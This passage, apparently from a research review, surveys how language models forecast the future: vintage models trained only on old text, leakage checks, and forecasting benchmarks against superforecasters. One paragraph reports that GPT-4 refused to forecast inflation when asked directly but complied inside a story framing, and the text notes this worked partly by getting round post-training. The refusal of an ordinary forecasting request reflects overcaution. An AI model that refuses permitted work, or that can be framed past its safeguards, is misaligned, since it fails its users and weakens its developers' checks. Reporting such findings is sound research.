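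This supports the worry about short steps, at least on a small scale. Suppose people in such a data set change jobs every five years on average. With 40 records a year, a model that always repeats the last employer is right 199 times out of 200. If it uses the same rule to predict 25 years ahead, it will be right less than 1% of the time. Training on the records in order rewards the rule for its success over short steps and never penalizes its errors over long ones.

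The models trained on ordered records did learn new facts faster, in 27% to 58% fewer steps than those trained on shuffled ones. That would help a developer keep a model up to date, which is a different aim from forecasting further ahead. Real text is also much richer than these records. Long histories and biographies describe decades of change within a single document, so a large model might learn about slow change whatever the order of its training documents.

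### Labelling every text with its date and source

The other proposal is to label every document in the training data with its true publication date and web address. A 2020 novel set in 2050 would then be labeled 2020, and a label of 2050 would mean that somebody really published the page that year, which a date in the text itself leaves unclear. The user could ask for a page labeled 2050 from a trusted address, such as the Alignment Forum's.

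Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the labels at random points in a document, with date and address in either order, so that people can also stop the model partway through a text and get its estimate of when and where the text appeared. The labels in the training data have to be truthful, because a model trained on wrong ones may reasonably treat a label of 2050 as another mistake. They recommend that developers commit, as visibly as possible, to labelling training data truthfully. Users could then put false dates in their prompts, because the model would have learned to predict the training data, not the prompts.

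Zhao and Zhu's shuffled model shows that a network can learn to use year labels. It did well when asked about a person's employer in 2005, 2010, 2015 or 2020. But those years were all in its records, and a label of 2050 would be new to any model trained today. The model would have to work out what that label means from how text changed between earlier years.

Labeling present-day text with future years would not fill the gap. Van Adrichem and colleagues in effect did this when they moved all the years in their dialogues forward by a fixed amount. The model's verb tenses then matched target years in the 2040s, but for a target of 2223 they fell back to 2022. Even where the method worked, it would have taught the model that the 2040s are just like the 2020s.

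### Asking for a probability

A simpler approach is to ask the model a direct question about the future instead of asking for a document dated in the future. An example is "What is the chance that most adults in France will have no paid work in 2045?" The model can answer this from the present, so it no longer matters whether it treats a future date on a document as the real date of writing.

A model asked about the future may still give the answer that a well-informed person of today would give, even if it could work out a better one. That answer is at least a forecast, and people can score it. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.23 on the Metaculus questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

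In one early experiment, asking for stories produced better predictions than asking directly. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked versions of ChatGPT with training data up to September 2021 about events in 2022. The models often did worse than random guessing when asked directly to predict the main acting Oscars. When GPT-4 instead wrote a story in which characters looked back on the event, it correctly named Will Smith as best actor in all of its answers and Jessica Chastain as best actress in 42%, though it missed the best picture. GPT-4 refused to predict monthly inflation and unemployment when asked directly, but gave figures when asked to write a scene in which Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, reviewed the past year in a speech.

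The refusals suggest that the stories worked partly by getting round the assistant's post-training, and that part of their success is little evidence of how well the model could predict anything. Training cutoffs are blurred, so the models may also have seen some later text, although they failed control questions about lottery numbers and basketball results. Powell's speech was dated October 2022, but its inflation figures were on average closer to the expectations American consumers had reported in a survey than to actual inflation. When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the figures were lower and less accurate.

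## What models trained only on old text show about foresight

Vintage language models, which are trained only on old text, are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a text predictor can forecast a changed world. A model whose training text ends in 1930 can make genuine forecasts about 1950, and people can check them immediately because they know what happened. The decades after 1930 brought nuclear weapons, computers and the end of the European empires, and the model's training text includes nothing from those decades, provided its developers managed to keep later text out.

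### Evans's proposal

The AI researcher Owain Evans coined the name and described what such models could do in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. One use is backtesting, as when investors test a trading rule on old prices. The training text of a model with a 2019 cutoff would predate the COVID-19 pandemic. Evans wanted to see whether such a model could have predicted a pandemic and how well, given the early news, it could forecast the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong.

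Evans also wanted to know whether a model could arrive at ideas that people had later, such as the web or blockchains for a model with a 1989 cutoff, or Newton's laws or the theory of evolution for one with a 1600 cutoff. A milder version of the test measures how improbable a new work is under a model trained on everything written before it, which would give a measure of how original special relativity was. Historians could use the same models to talk with something like a person from 1700, or to see what follows from combining Chinese and European books that no scholar of the time had read together.

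The main obstacle is the shortage of old text. Evans estimated that a model might need 50 trillion words and that a leading one might cost more than $200 million to train. The shortage may matter less for forecasting than for conversation, because the text missing from 1990 is mostly casual online chat, while scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias survive. Evans suggested filling the gap with paraphrases. A weak model trained on clean old text would write them, so that modern knowledge stays out. Developers would then train a stronger model on the enlarged collection.

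Even a perfect filter on dates would leave what Evans calls a shadow of the future, because the text that survives from 1900 is what later people thought worth keeping. If libraries have kept more books by the scientists who turned out to be right, a model's training data would contain a hint about who was right that nobody had in 1900.

### What talkie makes of the years after 1930

Talkie has 13 billion weights, and in April 2026 Levine and colleagues knew of no larger vintage model. As a first measure of its foresight, they calculated its surprisal, in bits per byte, at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The idea came from *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026), which presents a language model that accounts for when a text was written. Talkie's average surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly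 for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Once a model can rely only on grammar, common names and the sort of thing that usually happens, looking further ahead can't make its predictions much worse. If it can't predict who will be president in 1960, for example, it can't do much worse for 2000. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that 2000 was as easy to foresee from 1930 as 1960 was.

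People have also asked talkie about the future. The Decoder reports that it described a 2026 of steamships and penny novels and predicted that there would be no second world war, though it hedged about possible flashpoints. For another user, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, it predicted that there would be a world war in 1936, that flying machines would become everyday transport, and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. It also called talking pictures "overrated" and predicted that they would never replace silent films.

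A chatbot can predict war in one reply and peace in another, so a single striking hit or miss tells us little unless someone works out how often the model gives each answer. It is also unclear whether talkie was forecasting at all. Duvenaud, one of its developers, said in a tweet quoted by Futurism that the model does not seem able to work out its own cutoff date. Its reply about a dead sun in 1999 looks more like a line from an old story about the end of the world than an estimate.

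The coding test measures more directly what a model can do with something its era lacked. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts to write each new one. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be luck.

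Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026, but their page still listed it as a plan in mid-September. They estimated they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. They intend to measure how much forecasting improves with model size and how much it worsens as the model predicts further ahead.

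### TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the surprisal test with an earlier cutoff and a modern model for comparison. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They also scored talkie, Meta's Llama 3.1 and GPT-1900, a vintage model of 3.29 billion weights with a cutoff of 1900. The average surprisal, in bits per byte, was:

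| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

Llama's surprisal stayed roughly flat for events from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first, as expected of a model trained on text about nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the vintage models' surprisal rises because of their training cutoffs, not because of an oddity in how Wikipedia describes recent events.

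Llama's last two figures make it harder to infer foresight from such a test. Its surprisal rose as much on events from the first two years or so after its cutoff as talkie's did over 95 years. There were only 38 such events, too few for a firm conclusion, but most of the rise may come from the model never having read about an event. If so, the score would be a poor measure of how much the world has changed since the cutoff.

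A family of models with different cutoffs allows a cleaner comparison. Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-weight models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. An event in 1947 is 34 years past the earliest cutoff and one year past the latest. If both models are tested on the same sentence about that event, a difference in surprisal can't be due to one event having a longer name or duller description than another. It could still arise because the later model's training text contains newer words.

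All these models are weak by current standards and do poorly even on questions about events before their training cutoffs. Luo and colleagues described events to them and asked for the year and some further detail. The chat version of talkie got both right for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Scanning errors are part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, a model trained on raw machine-read pages achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. So if talkie fails to predict something, the text of 1930 may still have contained clues that a stronger model might have found.

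### What the extra bits consist of

Suppose a model averages 1.2 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.5 on a description of a later event. If that description is 100 bytes long, about one sentence, the extra 0.3 bits per byte add up to 30 bits. The model therefore assigns the description a probability 2³⁰ (about a billion) times lower than it would at 1.2 bits per byte.

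That doesn't establish a total failure of foresight, because the model may have given a false description of the same event an even lower probability. The true description takes 150 bits. If a false one takes 155 bits, the model gives the true description 2⁵, or 32, times the probability of the false one. If the false one takes 145 bits, the false description is 32 times as probable. The published averages include only true events, so they would be the same in both cases.

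Some of the 30 bits also come from new vocabulary rather than from events. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on Polish text published up to 1918 and tested them on matched sentences that differed only in whether a word belonged to the period or came later. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later vocabulary, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. If an English model had the same gap, one new ten-letter word would add 31 bits, slightly more than the whole excess in the example above.

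Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote everyday reasoning questions in nineteenth-century prose, so that "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Their surprisal measure also includes the words that give the event's year. The number 1964 is rare in the training text of a model from 1913, so the date itself adds to that model's surprisal.

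Researchers could remove the unfamiliar words, but this would sometimes be unfair. Someone in 1913 who foresaw broadcast pictures in every living room would deserve credit even without guessing the word "television". Describing television in plain words of the period would give that credit, but the writer would have to decide how much to explain, and an explanation can give away the answer.

The test events also come from sources written in hindsight, such as newspaper anniversaries and Wikipedia timelines, which record wars, assassinations and inventions but leave out the wars that did not start. If a forecaster in 1913 had given each of 200 possible upheavals a 5% chance and ten of them had happened, those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated. A test made up of only those ten upheavals would show ten bad misses and omit the 190 cases where a low probability was right.

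### Presidents, share prices and economic growth

Economists have built vintage models with much later cutoffs to test trading rules and forecasts on past data without using a model trained on the outcomes. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, released ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of chat models with a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, they gave each model a list of three consecutive American presidents with the dates they took office and had it fill in the next. In 73 attempts at elections after their cutoffs, the 26 models never named the winner. Several repeated the most recent president in their training data, and those with cutoffs from 2010 to 2013 named Bill Gates for 2020.

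This result should reassure the economists, since a model with a 1999 cutoff that named Barack Obama would almost certainly have seen later text. But the test can't measure foresight, because a correct answer would count as a leak and anybody would expect wrong answers. The test also records only the most probable name. A forecaster in 2015 who gave Donald Trump a 10% chance and somebody else 20% would have failed it, although 10% might have been a sensible estimate at the time.

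The same series did show some foresight over one day. He and colleagues had models read news about companies from 2007 to 2023 and traded on their readings the next day. They judged the results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain by how much the gains vary. The ChronoGPT strategy reached 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a larger modern model, so at least 54% of the modern model's predictive power did not depend on having seen later events in its training text. The rest could come from that memory or from the modern model's greater ability. But predicting a share price one day after a news report is very different from forecasting a changed world, and the market's reaction to good or bad news hardly changed over those years.

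In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether American economic growth had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2% than to a randomly chosen quarter with growth below 2%, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

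Modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, but memory may not explain all of that. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64, although more than half of the quarters came after its cutoff. It scored about 0.6 on those later quarters alone. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general expectations about dates and eras.

A model can get an AUC of 0.60 without using any information specific to a particular quarter beyond whether it came early or late. Suppose growth was strong in 30 of the first 50 quarters and 20 of the last 50, and the model gives every early quarter the same high score and every late one the same low score. Of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a strong quarter and a weak one, it ranks 30 × 30 = 900 correctly and 20 × 20 = 400 wrongly, and the other 1,200 are ties. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (900 + 600) / 2,500 = 0.60.

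A model could pick up that preference by luck, or it might have learned by 2011 that growth in rich countries was slowing, which would count as a modest forecast. The experiment can't show which happened. The score is also very uncertain because it covers only 53 later quarters, and its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.73. The same model scored 0.65 on whether the US central bank raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, for the 31 changes after its cutoff, and the researchers could not identify what it was relying on. They conclude that anyone testing a model for memory should compare it with models that can't have seen the answers, rather than with chance. Tests of foresight need the same care, because a score above 0.5 does not by itself show foresight.

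### Leaks

Luo and colleagues checked whether later text had leaked into vintage models' training data by asking the models about events after their cutoffs. Under their looser marking, which accepts any correct detail not given in the question, talkie's chat version showed knowledge of 0.9% of later events and TypewriterLM of at most 0.6%. These rates probably understate the leakage, since the models can't recall much of what they read. Talkie recalled 53.3% of earlier events under the same marking, so if leaked events are equally hard to recall, its true share would be closer to 1.7%.

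TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both facts to long-running publications. The library had dated every volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* to 1789, the year the series began, so recent volumes passed a filter for text from before 1914. An earlier version of talkie had learned about the Roosevelt presidency, and Levine and colleagues found that the 13-billion-weight model had also learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet the same 13-billion-weight model gave an answer denying that a second world war was coming, so a leaked fact may appear in response to one question and not another.

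Improving the filters is hard because people in the past also wrote about the future. Kocur's search for later dates in old Polish print found a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953. A filter that removed every page that mentions a later date would also remove the period's own forecasts, which are some of the most relevant evidence for a vintage model. Scanning errors also cause false alarms, as when the software read 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989.

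When developers use modern models to prepare training data, those models can add modern facts and style to it. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate new scanning systems tend to insert modern facts into old pages. They also used Claude as a judge while training talkie to converse, and afterward the smaller version replied in numbered lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited TypewriterLM's conversational training to replies built from the words of passages from before 1914.

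How much leaks matter depends on the test. An average over thousands of event descriptions hardly changes if 1% or 2% of them have leaked, so leaks are unlikely to explain why talkie's surprisal levels off. But if a test has a single spectacular answer, one leaked page could supply it.

### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a possible test in which researchers would give a model only observations from before relativity and some consistency requirements, then see whether it came up with principles like Einstein's. The paper names one recent attempt, the Machina Mirabilis project.

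The developer of that project also made GPT-1900, where the leakage problem appears again. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a page describing one version, the standard model's training data included some text from after 1900. The developer therefore trained a separate line of models on earlier text alone, then on physics writing from before 1900, then on conversations, and finally by reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. Even if no later text leaks into the training data, a designer who knows relativity can choose rewards that steer the model towards it.

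Failure by a model of this size would not prove much either. On a hard test of school science in Luo and colleagues' comparison, the basic GPT-1900 chose the right answer 23.9% of the time, about what guessing among four options would give. A model that does this badly at school science would be unlikely to find relativity even if the physics of 1900 contained everything needed to derive it.

Stronger models exist, but their training text includes accounts of how past scientific debates turned out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a modern model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two rival theories was a real reinterpretation of the evidence. The cases included relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, and dark energy against the idea that dust was dimming distant stars. The model was right in 87% of trials with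 the real names in place, but in only 48%, no better than chance, when everything was renamed. Only the relativity case stayed at 100%, because the form of its formula is recognizable under any name.

*Nothing from Something*, a 2026 paper, uses arithmetic instead of historical text. Small models were trained on arithmetic in which the number zero never appeared, then tested on problems that needed it. The models struggled with even this simple step, although earlier training on ordinary language helped. Similarly, Rocha and colleagues found that their networks could not continue a pattern beyond the part they had seen.

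A vintage model that discovered general relativity would be a remarkable achievement, but, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would be little evidence that such models can forecast society. Astronomers had already measured the small drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory explains, but people had not yet made the decisions that led to the Treaty of Versailles.

### True events against false ones

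A better test of foresight would pair each true event with closely matched false ones. For example, the true sentence "In 1936 Germany sends troops into the Rhineland" could be paired with the false "In 1936 France sends troops into the Rhineland". Every word in both appears in the training text of a model from 1930, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a difference in their probabilities. If the true sentence has a surprisal of 62 bits and the false one 60, the model gives the false one four times the probability. That may be only because "France" appeared more often in its training text, so the test would also need pairs in which France is the true answer. A fixed preference for one name then wouldn't improve the overall score.

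The false alternatives should come from documents of the time or from people who don't know the outcome, because a historian who knows what happened will tend to write alternatives that sound wrong. Newspapers from 1930 report on bills before parliament, disputed borders and elections with known candidates, each with several outcomes that looked possible then. Often nothing happened, and timelines leave those cases out. Including them would show whether a model predicts dramatic events too often as well as too rarely.

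Researchers would then repeat the test for events one, five, twenty and fifty years after the cutoff. They would plot how often the model gives the true version the higher probability at each distance, and find where it stops doing better than a comparison model that couldn't have predicted the events. The comparison model might have a much earlier cutoff, or use only the frequency of each word.

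Researchers need about 800 independent pairs at each distance to have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses. Luo and colleagues' collection averages about 70 events a decade. Events in the same war or election campaign are also correlated, so 800 pairs may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

No published study appears to have run this test on a vintage model. The closest is the benchmark in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which sets true answers against strong false ones but asks about the past. It covers English-language writing from 1831 to 1930 and tests whether a model's answers fit the period. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the answers, but commercial models did much better when models had to write their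 own answers. None of the models was fully convincing. This suggests that scoring probabilities reveals knowledge that vintage models' clumsy writing hides, which is a reason to score forecasts the same way.

A variant of the test would be closer to forecasting the world after successful alignment, because it would test whether a model can predict what follows an unprecedented event. Luo and colleagues suggest putting later events into a vintage model's prompt to see how it reacts. A researcher could tell a model trained on text up to 1930 that a single bomb can now destroy a city and that two rival powers both have it, then compare the probabilities it gives to forty years of direct war between them and to forty years without one. The researcher could use similar pairs of outcomes to test its predictions about who goes out to work once machines do the washing, or what happens to family size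 once people can reliably prevent pregnancy. The model's training text would cover wars, housework and large families but not these changes.

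## How well language models forecast real events now

Vintage models are weak, and their test questions usually come from people who know what happened. A live forecasting contest can avoid both problems by asking the strongest current models about undecided events. The organisers collect probabilities by a deadline and score them after the events resolve. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them at the deadline. Scoring has to wait for the events, so most contest questions resolve within months.

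In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The seasonal cup, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, attracts hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so the result doesn't show how AI compares with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

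### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench does make that comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced the latest results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. For market questions, forecasters see the platform's probability, or price, as it stood ten days before the deadline.

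The superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the deadline. For example, if the price is 70%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.04. The adjusted score is −0.05, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The institute then adds back the average market error and converts the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On this index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

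In January 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected by extrapolation that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026. By July, the institute could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, and the best of these came from the company Cassi AI. Tests of whether each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, and by August it scored 76.6 to their 75.6. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

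The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

### The 2024 baseline and the market price

The main critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its piece *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Its earlier piece *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also objects that the forecasters faced many questions in little time, and that AI developers now know which data series the questions come from.

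The benchmark uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of a group but not of discussion. The age of the forecasts matters less if the adjustment for question difficulty works. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the 2024 market questions had favoured the 39 superforecasters and found that correcting for the mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check didn't measure how well the same people would do now with current AI tools.

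Another objection is that a system can score well by repeating the market price. The institute had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market by 0.022 and 0.017. Chance alone could produce about two such results, although other people had singled out both entries before the analysis.

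Dominus describes the benchmark in this test as the price that entrants saw, but the adjusted score uses the deadline price, which is ten days newer and more accurate. About a quarter of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard score better than the older price, before allowing for luck. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price.

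Some systems can nevertheless forecast about as well as the market without seeing its price. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), eight models researched 54 questions that also had a price on the betting site Polymarket, with known prediction-market sites blocked. Six scored between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it. The sample is small, and the news articles the models read may have quoted odds, but copying those odds is unlikely to explain the whole result.

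Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100% when the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have scored only 0.0064 Brier points worse, so this one success is little evidence of better judgement.

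### Professionals against bots

In a separate comparison each season, Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and a group of automated forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots, chosen by their performance on other questions, into another. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question for each season. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

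| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Individual professionals took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. In Metaculus's spring results, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

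In both comparisons, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. This is strong evidence that these systems can predict events they have not read about, at least over a few months.

### What forecasting systems add to a text predictor

A text predictor gives probabilities from what it learned in training, while contest systems also look up current news. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning, and if the result is far from the market price, a model reconsiders it. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and some search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also corrects statistically for habitual biases.

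Averaging forecasts from several runs helps because squared error penalises large misses heavily. If two runs give 0.6 and 0.9 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average. The averaged forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625. Averaging helps less when every run makes the same mistake.

Without search, language models forecast individual events only modestly better than the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the wording of Polymarket questions. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Assigning every question a probability equal to the share that resolved "yes" would have scored 0.216. Memory probably doesn't explain the difference, because the best of the four, Opus 4.1, had an estimated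 training cutoff in March 2025.

Newer models show the same dependence on news. Wang and colleagues asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra's index score rose from 54.3 without search to 58.4 with it. A model's gain from search was closely related to the number of pages it read, and hardly related to its score without search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question when search was available, and other models overtook it.

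Search helped most when the decisive evidence was already public, such as a central bank's guidance before a rate decision. There is little evidence of that kind for a question about society in 2050. A forecasting system can find current news about AI, but not the results of experiments that haven't been run yet.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also change the model itself by rewarding accurate forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with questions made from the news. They collected about 248,000 articles published by five outlets between June 2023 and April 2025, and had one model write up to three questions from each. Another model removed questions that were ambiguous or that the article didn't answer, and rewrote those that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 questions. Most of the answers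 were names or places, as in a sample question about who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering. For each question, the model received up to five news extracts published at least a month before the outcome. It wrote several answers and gave each a probability q of being right. The reward was 2 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, and training made the model more likely to produce the attempts that earned higher rewards.

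The first 1 in the reward is a bonus for being right. Without it, a right answer given with 10% confidence earned only 0.19, so guessing on hard questions brought little reward, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The bonus reduced this to about 4%. Because the bonus doesn't depend on q, the highest expected reward still comes from stating the true chance of being right.

Chandak and colleagues tested the trained model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from five news outlets. It had a better Brier-style score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size, and answered more questions correctly than a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Some other large models answered more questions correctly than the trained model did. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. Sorting the training questions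 by date instead of shuffling them made no notable difference.

The gain on unfamiliar outlets suggests the model learned something general about forecasting news. But the news extracts went up to one month before each outcome, so the training rewarded skill at forecasting that far ahead.

### Tests on past events

Chandak and colleagues' test is a back-test, meaning that the events had already happened. Back-tests give quick results, but information about the outcome can leak in through the model's memory, the search tool or the question. The experiments with Metaculus questions showed that telling a model to ignore what it remembers does not work. A web page with an old date may contain later edits, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of something that happened afterwards. Over 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer. Training on questions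 with such leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

Wang and colleagues also ran a back-test. They used an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before their question date, and added web pages that a separate model had checked for information from after that date without seeing the question or the answer. That model rejected 16% of the pages. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the total gain from search, so leaks from the live web can't account for most of that gain. However, some questions came from writers who could see the outcomes, which may have affected what they chose to ask.

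### Longer horizons and unusual events

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests long-range forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, so researchers don't have to wait years to measure accuracy. In the game, computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen up to 210 turns later. The researchers then let the game continue and score the predictions.

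Nine models averaged a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the models did worse than that at the two longer distances. Their error on quantities, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns. The models also underestimated how likely bad outcomes were. For example, they estimated an amount of money that a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the most distant forecasts, about half of treasuries fell below it.

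The models could read the starting reports almost perfectly, so misreading was not the main problem. Lee and colleagues caution that skill in this simplified world may not carry over to the real one. Freeciv's rules also stay the same throughout the game, while a forecast of 2050 has to allow for changes in how society works.

Studies seldom sort real questions by how unusual the outcome was. Li, Li and Cong measured an event's prominence by its trading volume. Models did no worse on prominent events than on obscure ones before the training cutoff, but most did worse on prominent events after it. The models' errors also became more alike (their average correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.62), which makes averaging several models less useful for the events where it is most needed.

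Wang and colleagues found that models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on 76 of their 287 questions, with or without search. In one case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening takings. The models found this mistaken consensus through search and treated the few doubters' view as an unlikely extreme.

AI progress is the current forecasting topic closest to a world transformed by AI, and forecasters have done poorly on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that Alpöge had found with Claude. One such surprise is compatible with good forecasting, since 5% events happen one time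 in twenty. Several could come from one mistaken view about the pace of AI, and would then count as one error rather than many. But that view would also affect any forecast of a world with aligned AI.

### False memories of similar events

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) connect forecasting errors to what models recall about the past. They asked four leading models about 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024, and checked the outcomes and details the models gave. They also had the models forecast other questions, and compared each forecast's error with the model's recall of the ten most similar past questions.

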